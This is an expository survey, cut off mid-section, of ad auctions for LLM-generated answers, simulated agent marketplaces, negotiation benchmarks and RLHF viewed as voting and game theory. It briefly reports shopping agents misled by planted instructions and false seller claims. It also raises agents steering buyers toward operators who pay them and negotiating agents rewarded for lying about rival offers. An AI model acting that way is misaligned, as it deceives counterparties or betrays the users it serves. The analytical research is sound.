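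*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's next design, which sells space in a summary of several ads. The auction gives each ad a "prominence", and a language model then writes a summary that is supposed to match it. In the simplest version, prominence is an ad's share of a fixed number of words. The mechanism is truthful if a higher bid brings more prominence, more prominence brings more clicks on average, the system predicts those clicks without bias, and payments follow the standard formula for truthful auctions.

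For that version, Dubey and colleagues worked out the division of words that maximizes advertisers' total value. They scored each ad by multiplying its bid by its predicted click rate, then reducing the result for lower positions. Each extra word adds fewer clicks than the last. If an ad's click rate grows with the square root of its share of the words, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the scores. In one of their examples, three ads for golf lessons shared 60 words. With scores of 0.645, 0.641 and 0.617 before the position discount, they got 25, 20 and 15 words. With scores of 0.764, 0.710 and 0.113, they got 35, 25 and 0 words, and the summary no longer mentioned a programme for children.

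*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction for mentions in a language model's answer to a user's question. Lahaie, a founder of Microsoft's New York lab, was by then at Google, and his three co-authors were at the University of Maryland. The design adapts retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches relevant documents before the model writes its answer. The auction fetches ads instead. For each segment of text, such as a sentence, it multiplies every ad's relevance by its bid and by a random factor. The ad with the highest result gets a mention, and if the user clicks on it, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have won with the same random factors.

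An ad's chance of winning is proportional to its relevance times its bid. In the main experiment, a user asked for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A bookseller with a relevance of 0.87 and a bid of 3 had a 54 percent chance of winning in each sentence, while a coffee shop with a relevance of 0.26 and a bid of 2 had an 11 percent chance. Advertisers do best by bidding honestly, whatever the others do, if the relevance scores match click rates and do not depend on earlier segments.

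Hajiaghayi and colleagues ran the auction 500 times and compared the answers with ones written without ads, on a scale where 1 means no difference in meaning. Selling three sentences one at a time earned 37.1 percent of the maximum possible revenue, with a similarity of 0.700. Selling three mentions together and having the model place them raised similarity slightly, to 0.715, but earned 23.8 percent of the maximum, more than a third less. The test used one question and invented advertisers, so the trade-off could be quite different elsewhere.

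Other researchers auctioned whole replies. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), by Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken, presents MOSAIC, which generates several candidate replies and selects one using the advertisers' reported preferences. Its payments make it best for an advertiser to be truthful about both its bid and its model, whereas the token auction assumed that advertisers were truthful about their models. MOSAIC guarantees only approximately that no advertiser ends up with a loss.

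Google's researchers returned to a format closer to search advertising in *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025), which auctions places for ads within a generated text. The top slot on a search page is the best one for every advertiser, but the best place within a text depends on the ad. In a text about keeping pets, for example, a dog-food ad does better after a sentence on diet than after one on visits to the vet. The auction therefore needs a predicted click rate for every combination of ad and place, which language models can estimate from the context.

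Ads in the same text also compete for attention. Suppose A's ad would get a click half the time if it appeared alone and B's a third of the time, and a click is worth $10 to A and $1 to B. A's ad alone produces $5 of value on average. In one of the two models of readers that Balseiro and colleagues used, showing both ads lowers the click rates to 40 and 20 percent and the total value to $4.20, so the auction should leave B out. For this model, they found a truthful mechanism that maximizes welfare and runs quickly. In the other model, readers go through the ads in order and stop after a click. The truthful mechanism for that model only approximates the maximum welfare, and its guarantee weakens as the number of places for ads grows.

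The newest designs give more weight to the answer around the ads. *LLM-Auction* (2025) has the language model itself determine how bids affect the response, and penalizes it for departing from its original behaviour. It defines truthfulness separately for ordinary bidders and for bidders that maximize value, as autobidders do. *LERA* (2026) builds on retrieval in two stages and is truthful under certain assumptions, including that its advance estimates of an ad's value are right on average.

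Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, leave the chatbot's answer unchanged and insert finished ads between its passages. Advertisers bid on broad "genres" such as airlines or hotels, so they never see a user's question. If an advertiser bids $4 for airlines and $1 for hotels, and the system estimates that a place in the text is 70 percent about airlines and 10 percent about hotels, the advertiser's bid for that place is $2.90. The system charges VCG prices. Truthful bidding is only approximately optimal, because a genre can group together users whom an advertiser values differently. For example, a budget airline would like to bid more for families than for business travellers but has to submit one bid for both.

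Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, instead let ad-free material compete with the advertisers. They assign this material a value that rises with its relevance to the question. An ad may take part only if its bid is at least that value divided by the ad's relevance. If the material is worth $0.60, an ad with a relevance of 0.3 needs a bid of at least $2, and one with a relevance of 0.1 needs at least $6. The mechanism is truthful. Han and Dai report that it brought in more revenue than the auction by Hajiaghayi and colleagues and kept answers closer to their ad-free versions.

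### Where the reader's interests come in

Truthful bidding protects the auctioneer from misleading bids, but the reader can still get misleading advice. The alignment question is whose benefit the auction counts, because the language model serves a reader who wants a good answer, advertisers who want attention and a platform that wants revenue.

| What advertisers buy | What the auction tries to maximize | What protects the answer |
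|---|---|---|
| Influence on each token | Fit with the advertisers' models, weighted by bids | Nothing in the rule |
| Words in a summary of ads | Advertisers' value from clicks | A word limit |
| A mention in a segment | A version of advertisers' welfare that leaves every bidder some chance | Relevance scores |
| A place in generated text | Advertisers' value, or the platform's revenue | A limit on the number of ads |
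| An ad inserted by genre | Advertisers' estimated value | Unchanged text, screened ads and labels |
| A mention that beats the ad-free material | Advertisers' value plus the value of that material | A minimum bid and a penalty for straying from relevance |

Google researchers wrote three of the designs, the auctions over tokens, summaries and places, each with at most one outside co-author. None of the three treats the reader's benefit as a separate part of its objective. Balseiro and colleagues define welfare as the platform's revenue plus the advertisers' gains. Readers affect this sum through their clicks, which only partly reflect their interests. Suppose ad A brings its advertiser 50 cents on average and ad B brings 30 cents. Ad A sends readers to a poor hotel that leaves them the equivalent of 40 cents worse off, while ad B's hotel leaves them 10 cents better off. The auction chooses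 A, even though adding the effect on readers would make the total 10 cents for A and 40 cents for B.

Dubey and colleagues want their model's summaries to be accurate. They also want the model to be "faithful", by which they mean that readers' attention should match the prominence set by the auction. In the auction by Balseiro and colleagues, the platform can also choose the order of the content and have the model write the text to match, so a bid could affect which advice comes first. This matters more in an answer that readers take to be independent than in a text they know is an ad. The token auction by Dütting and colleagues is likewise easiest to defend in the commercial space they designed it for.

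Feizi and colleagues had proposed an alternative in 2023, an auction that scores each version of an answer on the bid, the predicted click rate and the predicted satisfaction of the user. They left the exact formula open and described the aim as long-term revenue, which depends on keeping users. Under that aim, users' interests count only as far as a bad answer would drive them away, and users may stay satisfied if they never find out that a better hotel was available.

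The minimum bid used by Han and Dai makes the reader's loss explicit, but an ad with little relevance can still get in if its owner bids enough, which is $6 in the example above. The platform chooses the formula for the value of the ad-free material, and setting that value too low lets in more ads. Their further penalty pulls the text towards a mix in which every ad that met its minimum appears in proportion to its relevance, rather than all the way back to an ad-free answer.

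Measuring quality is also difficult, because an answer's similarity to the ad-free version doesn't show whether readers recognized the ad or whether the advice was independent. Hajiaghayi and colleagues tested a simple alternative that puts the ads at the end of the answer instead of working them into the text. It had the lowest similarity, 0.671, although readers can more easily ignore ads at the end. Working the ads into the text gave higher similarity, but it turned a recommendation for the novel *The Help* into praise for a maker of computer chips.

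Disclosure addresses the second of these problems. Xu and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's policy that an ad is deceptive if it misleads consumers into thinking it is independent. With inserted ads, the platform can label each one and check it in advance. Labelling is harder in the token auction because a bid only changes the probability of a word. In the earlier example, A's bid raises the probability of "flight" from 0.3 to 0.633, so the word might have appeared without the bid. The platform could label the whole text as an ad, which suits a reserved space, but in an otherwise ordinary answer it could not mark exactly which words an advertiser had paid for.

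In a survey of 48 people that Xu and colleagues ran in April 2025, 64.6 percent called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2 percent called them acceptable. The sample is small, and people may tolerate ads in practice that they reject in a survey. Many respondents worried about hidden ads influencing them. Labeling the ads would address that worry but would not change which ad wins, so readers would still see a low-quality hotel if it paid more.

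### From the papers to products

Companies have strong reasons to put ads in AI answers. Xu and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures of more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and over 50 million consumer subscribers, about one subscriber for every 18 users. They also put Google's 2024 advertising revenue at more than $260 billion. Balseiro and colleagues cite two early examples as motivation, Microsoft's tests of ads in Bing's AI search in 2023 and the ads that Perplexity, an AI search company, began showing in its chatbot in 2024.

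Companies have sold ads in AI answers, but these examples do not show that any of them used an auction described here. A chatbot can show labelled ads beside or below an answer and price them with an ordinary search auction such as GSP. Xu and colleagues designed their genres to work like keywords so that a company could reuse much of its existing ad system. A platform needs a new kind of auction mainly if it wants bids to affect the wording or where ads appear within the text.

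The evidence in Google's papers comes from theory, simulations and demonstrations. Dubey and colleagues used ads and summaries written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, with randomly generated bids and click rates. They noted that measuring real clicks would require deploying the system in a live product, which was beyond the scope of their work. *PILA* (2026), which proposes a way to add ads to existing AI systems without changing the underlying model, describes the auction papers as mainly theoretical and not practical for generating such ads. Its method competes with theirs, so this judgement is not neutral, but it is consistent with the lack of live tests in Dubey and colleagues' work.

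A company may publish an auction design and never use it in a product, or use one without disclosing the details, as Google did with squashing. To find out whether bids affect a chatbot's wording, an outsider would need to compare answers to the same question with and without an advertiser's bid, and only the platform can run that comparison at scale.

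## Microsoft's tests of agents that buy, sell and bargain

While Google's researchers designed auctions for text, Microsoft's studied what would happen if language models shopped for people. They described what they expected in a short essay in May 2025. By October, several of them had helped build a simulated market where agents could do this shopping. A test of bargaining followed in 2026.

### The argument of "The Agentic Economy"

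In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents will change the economy mainly by making it easier for customers and businesses to communicate, and less by speeding up work people already do. The essay is close to a statement by Microsoft's whole Economics and Computation group, because its ten authors include all nine researchers, excluding trainees, whom the group listed in September 2026.

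One of their examples is a customer who would like a new tax preparer but doesn't want to explain her finances again. Suppose the new preparer charges $100 less, but explaining her finances would take three hours, which she values at $50 each. She doesn't switch, because she would spend $150 worth of time to save $100. If an agent that already knows her finances can explain them for $5, she switches and gains $95.

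This requires an assistant agent for the customer and a service agent for the business that can deal with each other. In 2025 few agents could do this. Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie answered people's questions on behalf of a single company. More general agents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could visit other companies' websites, but mostly by clicking through pages built for people. If a caterer's website has only a contact form, such an agent can do little more than fill it in.

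Rothschild and colleagues then ask who would control these conversations. Companies such as Amazon, Expedia and OpenTable, which takes restaurant bookings, earn fees partly because they give buyers and sellers a standard way to deal with each other. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language have less need for that standard, so these companies could lose power. But an agent's owner may restrict which businesses it can talk to, even if it is able to talk to any of them. In an "agentic walled garden", one company supplies the assistants and decides which businesses they can reach, much as the owner of an app store does. In a "web of agents", people and businesses control their own agents, and any agent can deal with any other.

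Advertising would also change, because an assistant can consider far more businesses than a person can. Attention would be less scarce, and businesses would compete for honest customer feedback instead. Rothschild and colleagues still think paid placement is very likely wherever one company controls the ranking of businesses, which could happen even on an open web if one search service dominates. They also expect very small payments to replace some subscriptions, because an agent can handle payments of a few cents that would not be worth a person's time.

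Microsoft has reasons to want either an open web of agents or walled gardens. The essay lists Microsoft Copilot, along with Apple's, Google's and Meta's assistants, among those whose owners are well placed to build walled gardens. It warns that a few dominant companies could use that position to "extract substantial profits". If Copilot became the main way people shop, Microsoft could charge businesses for access to its users. But Amazon is far ahead of Microsoft in online shopping, Google is far ahead in search advertising, and an open web would make it harder for them to shut Copilot out. Microsoft could also sell computing to agents on an open web, whoever owned them. An open web therefore probably suits Microsoft better for now, though a closed platform would suit it better if Copilot pulled ahead. The essay favours the open web, which fits Microsoft's present interests, but its inclusion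 of Copilot on the list suggests that it wasn't written only to please the company.

Rothschild and colleagues also give reasons to doubt their own case. Besides passing messages, existing platforms check sellers, settle disputes and help people find things. A closed platform could keep out fraudulent agents and insure customers against an agent's mistakes. An open web would need many companies and governments to agree on standards, and would still need ways to find agents and decide which to trust. In a 2026 interview with Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, Rothschild added that broad agreement on identity checks, liability and security would have to come first. He thought platforms that keep customers mainly by making it hard to leave would probably lose power, and expected them to put up technical and contractual barriers against outside agents.

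The essay contains no formal model and no data. A later theoretical paper with Lucier as its contact author, *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), is about markets where agents make products easier to find and inspect. Neither work shows how well actual language models shop.

### A market of simulated customers

*Magentic Marketplace* appeared on October 31, 2025, with 24 authors, one from Arizona State University and the rest from Microsoft. Saleema Amershi of AI Frontiers was the principal investigator. Hofman, Lucier and Mobius of the economics group were among the 11 core contributors, and Goldstein, Immorlica, Rothschild and Slivkins also contributed, so most of the people who wrote the essay helped to test it.

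In the simulator, as in Bansal's example, a customer's agent searches, sends messages and then buys. The search returns only the names and descriptions of businesses, so the agent has to choose which businesses to ask about things like prices and parking. A business's agent can answer with a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices, and the customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying.

Customers' agents don't know at the start which businesses can meet the request, and businesses' agents don't know what customers want or can spend. The researchers let every agent contact every other, which ruled out walled gardens. Their market still has a single operator, so it is more like an open marketplace than a web that nobody controls.

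The researchers invented the customers and businesses, partly with the help of language models. One set of businesses was Mexican restaurants and the other was home-improvement contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. For each order, the researchers created several businesses that sold the right items, but only some of these businesses also had the right features. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

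The customer's gain from a purchase, or utility, is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what it is worth to the customer to have the whole request met, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets all of it and 0 if anything is missing, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. Consumer welfare is the sum of *U* over all purchases.

One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose three restaurants sell the dish at an average price of $11, so *V* is $22.

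| Restaurant | Price | Features | Customer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 | Seating and music | 22 − 12 = $10 |
| B | $10 | Seating and music | 22 − 10 = $12 |
| C | $9 | Seating, no music | 0 − 9 = −$9 |

The researchers compared the agents with four fixed rules, which use different amounts of information. For this customer, the rules would give these results:

| Rule | Choice | Average utility |
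|---|---|---|
| Pick at random among restaurants with the dish | A, B or C | $4.33 |
| Pick the cheapest restaurant with the dish | C | −$9 |
| Pick at random among those with the dish and the features | A or B | $11 |
| Pick the cheapest that meets the whole request (the optimum) | B | $12 |

In the more realistic condition, agents wrote their own queries, and the search matched them against menus and returned ten businesses at a time. The commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did better than choosing at random among businesses with matching menus or choosing by price alone. Those two rules are fairly easy to beat, because they ignore features and the utility formula heavily penalizes a missing one. Still, the result shows that the agents learned something useful by asking questions.

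With "perfect search", the simulator gave each agent the three best matches for its customer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came very close to the optimum, and beat random choice among businesses that met the whole request. According to the paper's abstract, models can approach optimal welfare only under ideal search conditions. In its blog post on *Magentic Marketplace*, however, Microsoft describes GPT-5 as near-optimal with ordinary search too. The number of search results may explain some of the difference, because GPT-5 did much better with a short list than with a long one.

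Results for openly available models varied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did better than GPT-4o with the restaurants under both kinds of search. Alibaba's Qwen3-14b did badly throughout. It sometimes stopped before paying, bought far too much, or took a wrong action while generating text that criticized that action.

### More choice and worse purchases

The possible benefits described in the essay depend on assistants that can consider more businesses than people can. To test this, the researchers varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Every model did worse with the longer list. The welfare figures below are approximate totals from the blog post for the larger restaurant market, where the optimum was about 2,200. The last column gives the declines reported in the paper.

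| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | – |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 to 1,400 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65.4% |

The range for GPT-5 comes from an inconsistency in the blog post. Its text gives a final figure of 1,400, a fall of 30 percent, but its chart description gives about 1,100, which agrees with the paper. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in this experiment, so the 44 percent fall may overstate the problem for the same model with more reasoning.

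Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clearest exception, contacted more than a hundred and still did worse than with three. Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what its customer wanted. The researchers suspect that a long list fills the conversation with poor matches, so the model has more text to keep track of and the first offer to arrive is more likely to be bad.

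That matters more because agents tended not to wait for other offers. When several proposals arrived one after another, models chose the first 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never the third. The researchers call this first-proposal bias. GPT-4o chose the first proposal every time with the restaurants, and Sonnet 4.5 did so 93 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, 60 percent with contractors. A business's place in the search results made little difference to the commercial models.

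Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 purchases. The weakest result was 60 percent, or nine in 15, and an agent choosing at random among three proposals would pick the first at least that often only about 3 percent of the time. It is therefore fairly certain that the bias toward the first proposal exists, but its size is uncertain. The advantage of replying first is given as 10 to 30 times in the abstract, but it was 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 with contractors.

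In the flautas example, an agent that messages all three restaurants and buys from whichever replies first gains $4.33 on average, no better than picking at random from the menus. If it rejects C for having no music but still takes the first reply from the other two, it gains $11 on average. If it waits and compares every offer, it gains $12. Most of the loss therefore comes from failing to check the offer, and a smaller part from failing to compare prices. If buyers take the first reply, B could cut its price to $8 and still lose the sale because A's agent answered a second sooner, so both restaurants would do better to spend money on faster replies than on better food.

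Accepting an early offer can be reasonable, because waiting for B after A's offer saves the customer at most $2. But the simulator doesn't penalize agents for taking time or sending messages, so an agent loses nothing by waiting.

The researchers also included dishonest businesses, and models differed widely in how easily false claims and planted instructions misled them.

The experiments used a static market and synthetic data. Customers did not return to good restaurants or warn others about bad ones, so sellers could not gain or lose a reputation. Real customers may accept a restaurant without live music if the food is cheap enough, but the formula assigns that meal no value. The companies that made the tested models have since released stronger ones.

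### Mistakes and misaligned incentives

*Magentic Marketplace* attributes the lost welfare to "agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives". An agent makes a mistake when it pursues its principal's goal badly. Incentives are misaligned when the agent, or the company that runs it, gains from something the principal would not want.

The agent might buy the flautas from A for $12, although B offered them for $10, either because it took the first offer or because A pays the agent's operator $3 for every order. The customer loses $2 in both cases and cannot tell why from the receipt or signed payment records. An experimenter could find out by removing the fee and running the purchase again. If the agent now chooses B, the fee was the cause.

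An agent's mistakes call for better training or a market that shows several offers side by side, while a hidden fee calls for disclosure, legal liability or an operator that only the customer pays. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, but it might also be better at steering customers towards whoever pays its operator. The researchers recommend that agents assist people instead of replacing them when a lot is at stake. This works well against mistakes, since a person who sees both offers will notice that B is cheaper, but it does little against an agent whose operator is paid to show her only A.

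In the simulator, nobody pays the customers' agents, and their instructions are to get the most utility for the customer. Misaligned incentives of this kind could not have caused the losses, so the researchers' statement describes their design and not agents in general. The essay had raised the harder case of a company that supplies the assistant and also profits from the market where the assistant shops. The simulator could be used to study that case, for instance by letting the operator sell places in the search results and instructing the agents to favour the buyers.

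### Bargaining over one price

A customer's agent can also find the right seller and then pay too much. AI Frontiers' *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which Microsoft published on May 11, 2026, tests for this. None of its nine authors is on the economics group's list, though they thank Lucier and three others for feedback.

In one of the benchmark's two tasks, a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent over a single product. Each side has a private limit, which is the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. Outcome optimality measures how much of the gap between the limits the agent wins for its principal:

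outcome optimality = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

Due diligence measures how the agent reached its outcome. The score is the share of decisions in which the agent did what a competent negotiator would do, as determined by a fixed procedure. Examples include gathering information first, opening with a favourable offer, and conceding only after trying better options.

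Suppose the buyer's limit is $100, the seller's is $60, and the seller opens at $110. The buyer's agent looks up the product and offers $65. When the seller comes down to $105, the agent jumps to $95, then accepts $98 with several rounds left. Its outcome optimality is (100 − 98) ÷ 40 = 0.05. A competent negotiator would have made the first two moves but not the last two, so its due diligence is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The benchmark splits both scores at 0.5 and classes this agent as "ineffective", meaning diligent but unsuccessful. If the agent had accepted $98 without looking anything up or making an offer, it would have been "negligent". An agent with a good result and poor diligence is "lucky", and one that does well on both is "robust".

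In the other task, the agent schedules a meeting. It has data on how much its user likes each free time, and the person who wants the meeting has the opposite preferences. The benchmark scores the chosen time on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Four models took the tests against Gemini 3 Flash, which always proposed first. Negotiations lasted at most ten rounds. Each model ran once with a basic prompt that explained its role and tools, and once with a "defensive" prompt that also told it to consult every source and push for the best possible result.

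| Model | Meetings: share "robust" | Price: most common result | Gain from the defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | Negligent (95%) | Almost none |
| GPT-5.4 | More than 50% | Ineffective (about 90%) | +0.21 for meetings, +0.12 for prices |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | More than 50% | Ineffective (about 90%) | In between |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | Ineffective (about 90%) | In between |

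Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have shown few problems. But all four models had an average price outcome at or near zero, which in the example means paying close to $100. Telling GPT-5.4 to try harder would have saved the user in the example about $5 of the $40 at stake.

The scheduling results are harder to interpret. Microsoft says that agents settled below the midpoint on average, but also that Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90 percent of tasks. A robust result scores at least 0.5, so Gemini's average must have been at least 0.45. It could have fallen below the midpoint only if most of its robust results were at or just above 0.5. The two statements may instead refer to different prompts.

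The price results suggest that bad bargaining is not simply a lack of ability. Gemini 3 Flash played the seller in every negotiation and won nearly everything, but when it also played the buyer, it won almost nothing in that role, even with a higher reasoning setting, so something about the buyer's position must have hurt it. The seller always opened with a price above the buyer's limit. A buyer that treated this price as a starting point and haggled down to just under its limit would have got exactly these results.

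*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a competing benchmark, makes the related objection that an agent's score depends partly on which language model plays the other side. Microsoft used the same seller throughout, so the comparison between buyers is fair, but the results don't show how those buyers would do against a different seller. The competing benchmark instead scripts the other side's economic decisions.

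Outcome optimality also differs from welfare because it measures only the user's share of the gains from a deal. In the example, any deal creates $40, and the price only divides that sum between buyer and seller. Welfare falls when the two sides fail to agree. If every buyer used a tougher agent and one deal in ten collapsed as a result, the average loss would be $4 per negotiation, shared by buyers and sellers. An economist designing the market would care about those collapses.

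Microsoft acknowledges further limits. The benchmark treats each negotiation as a single encounter, so an agent loses nothing by damaging a working relationship it would need later. The scenarios are in English, are set in American business, and involve only two agents. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) had reported in April that some failures appear only when many agents interact, and that tests of single agents miss them.

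### Later models and related tests

Three months after publishing the benchmark, AI Frontiers reported very different scores. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained it on adapted versions of the two tasks and on four negotiation games from earlier research. For the price task, the model first learned from examples of bargaining. It then practised complete negotiations and received a single reward after each, equal to the buyer's share of the gap between the two limits.

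| Model | Price negotiation | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.174 | 0.301 |
| Small model trained on the task | 0.838 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.804 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.767 | 0.573 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.727 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.702 |

In the earlier example, GPT-4.1 would now pay about $68 instead of nearly $100, and GPT-5.5 would pay less than $61. GPT-4.1 is the same model that scored near zero in May, so the adapted task must have been much easier for the buyer, perhaps because of a weaker seller or a different prompt. The May result is therefore weak evidence that language models cannot bargain. GPT-5.5's lead over the three older models in August is better evidence that models have improved than GPT-4.1's higher score, because all four faced the same version of the task.

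Hua and colleagues blame bad bargaining on the way developers train assistants. People like an assistant that is open, agreeable and keen to reach a conclusion, but these traits lead a negotiator to reveal its principal's limit and to give way at the first sign of resistance. This falls between a mistake and a misaligned incentive, because the agent gains nothing from the seller but its training rewarded behaviour that happens to help the other side. After further training, 78 percent of the small model's opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3 percent, which suggests that training can change these habits.

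The training has drawbacks that the scores don't measure. In any completed deal the buyer's share and the seller's share add up to one, so training everyone's agents this way cannot raise everyone's score. The reward also depends only on the final result, so an agent that falsely claims to have another offer at $65 earns as much as one that gets the same price honestly. Anyone training such an agent for real customers would need a standard other than outcome optimality to decide which tactics to allow.

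All six authors had also worked on the original benchmark, so the August paper is not an independent replication. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), by other researchers, measured how much more a shopping agent will pay for a product because of a marketing cue, and found that agents strongly favour options that come first. This resembles first-proposal bias, but it concerns choosing among available products rather than deciding whether to wait for another seller.

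*BazaarBench* (2026) addresses one of the main gaps in Microsoft's marketplace by letting a market continue over time. Its agents buy and sell second-hand goods for their users, and each has a stock of items, a maximum price for buying and a minimum for selling. The researchers saved three markets partway through and continued each with every combination of five models and three sets of instructions, for a total of 45 continuations. Agents kept their histories from the saved market, and the researchers can use the platform's records of ownership and condition to trace each safety failure to the sales it affected. Neither study reruns Microsoft's marketplace with newer models, so it is unclear whether a model as strong as GPT-5.5 would wait for a second offer.

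## Human preferences treated as votes and games

Hua and colleagues blamed bad bargaining partly on training that rewards assistants for being agreeable. Much of that training is RLHF, which relies on raters' comparisons of a model's answers. Economists are familiar with the kind of problem the developer faces here, which is how to combine many people's stated preferences into one decision when some of them may misreport.

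### From comparisons to a single score

Standard RLHF gives each answer a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(B)</sup>),

where *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win about 73 percent of comparisons. The developer finds the scores that best fit the recorded comparisons, then trains the model to write high-scoring answers without moving too far from the original model.

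If every pair of answers appears equally often in the data, the answer with the highest average share of wins gets the highest fitted score. This is equivalent to an election by Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell made this connection in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

A Borda count can elect one candidate even though most voters prefer another. For example, 60 percent of raters might prefer A to B, and the data might also include a slightly worse copy of B. A then wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the other two. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the copy, for an average of 70 percent, so B gets the highest score. Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice.

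### A cycle that no score can represent

The Bradley-Terry model has more trouble when preferences run in a circle. Take three equal groups of raters who rank three answers differently:

- Group 1 prefers A, then B, then C.
- Group 2 prefers B, then C, then A.
- Group 3 prefers C, then A, then B.

A beats B with the support of groups 1 and 3, B beats C with groups 1 and 2, and C beats A with groups 2 and 3. Each answer beats the next by two thirds to one third. The formula gives A two thirds of its comparisons with B only if A's score is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. B's score must exceed C's by the same amount, and C's must exceed A's. Together, these gaps would put A's score about 2.08 above itself, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

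Equal scores give the developer no reason to change the model. If it started out answering A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, it would keep doing so, even though a model that always answered C would win about 62 percent of comparisons against it. Real data are also noisy, and Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a tiny difference in scores can lead to a completely different model. If chance gives A a slightly higher score, hard training on that score makes the model answer A almost every time, even though two thirds of the raters prefer C to A.

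Another goal comes from game theory. Two models answer the same question, and a rater picks the better answer. In an equilibrium of this preference game, each model uses a mix of answers that wins at least half the time against any other mix. Here the equilibrium mixes A, B and C equally. Against this mix, A ties with itself, wins two thirds of the time against B and one third against C, which averages to one half. B and C also average one half. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, have known this solution since the 1960s and call it a minimax winner. In the earlier example with the near-copy, the equilibrium is always to answer A.

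The equal mix is fairer than always answering A, but it isn't better on average. Always answering A gives group 1 its first choice, group 3 its second and group 2 its last. Under the mix, every group gets its first, second and last choices a third of the time each. A model that could identify each user's group would do better than either by giving everyone their first choice.

### Training a model against itself

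Earlier methods for finding such an equilibrium trained two models against each other, which is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues proved that one model is enough. The preference game is symmetric, so a model can play against its own answers. Their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), repeats two steps:

1. Sample answers from the current model and compare them. The reward for an answer is the share of the model's own answers that it beats.
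2. Multiply the probability of each answer by *e*<sup>reward/η</sup>, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

A larger η means a smaller step. Suppose the model in the three-group example currently answers A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each. The rewards are 0.500 for A, 0.433 for B and 0.567 for C. With η at 0.1, the next model answers A 55 percent of the time, B 9 percent and C 36 percent. C gains because it beats the model's most common answer. Once C is common, B starts to gain, and then A. The percentages keep cycling, but with small enough steps their averages over many rounds approach one third for each answer. The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds rather than to the last model, but a developer would normally want to release a single model.

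Swamy and colleagues also proved that standard RLHF can miss the equilibrium even when the scores are not tied. In their example, 70 percent of raters prefer A to B, everyone prefers B to C, and everyone prefers C to A. The equilibrium mix is 5/12 A, 5/12 B and 1/6 C. Scores fitted to an equal number of comparisons for each pair rank B first, C second and A last. If the original model gives all three answers equally often, training on those scores makes A the rarest answer, however strong the penalty for moving away from that model.

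None of the experiments used language models. In the simplest one, Swamy and colleagues varied the sizes of three groups that had preferences over three options. SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while a method that kept updating a reward model typically settled on one option. The other experiments used simulated robots. When a single reward explained the preferences, SPO learned about as fast as the reward-model method or faster. When the researchers reversed some comparisons at random, SPO performed about as well as the reward-model method on some tasks but noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out random mistakes. The preference game is therefore more useful when raters disagree than when they only make errors. A developer may find it hard to tell from a set of comparisons whether the raters disagree or are making errors.

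Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on the same problem at about the same time. Their method, Nash-MD, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes both the last model and the average of the models produced during training converge. They tested it on summarizing documents.

### Direct Nash Optimization

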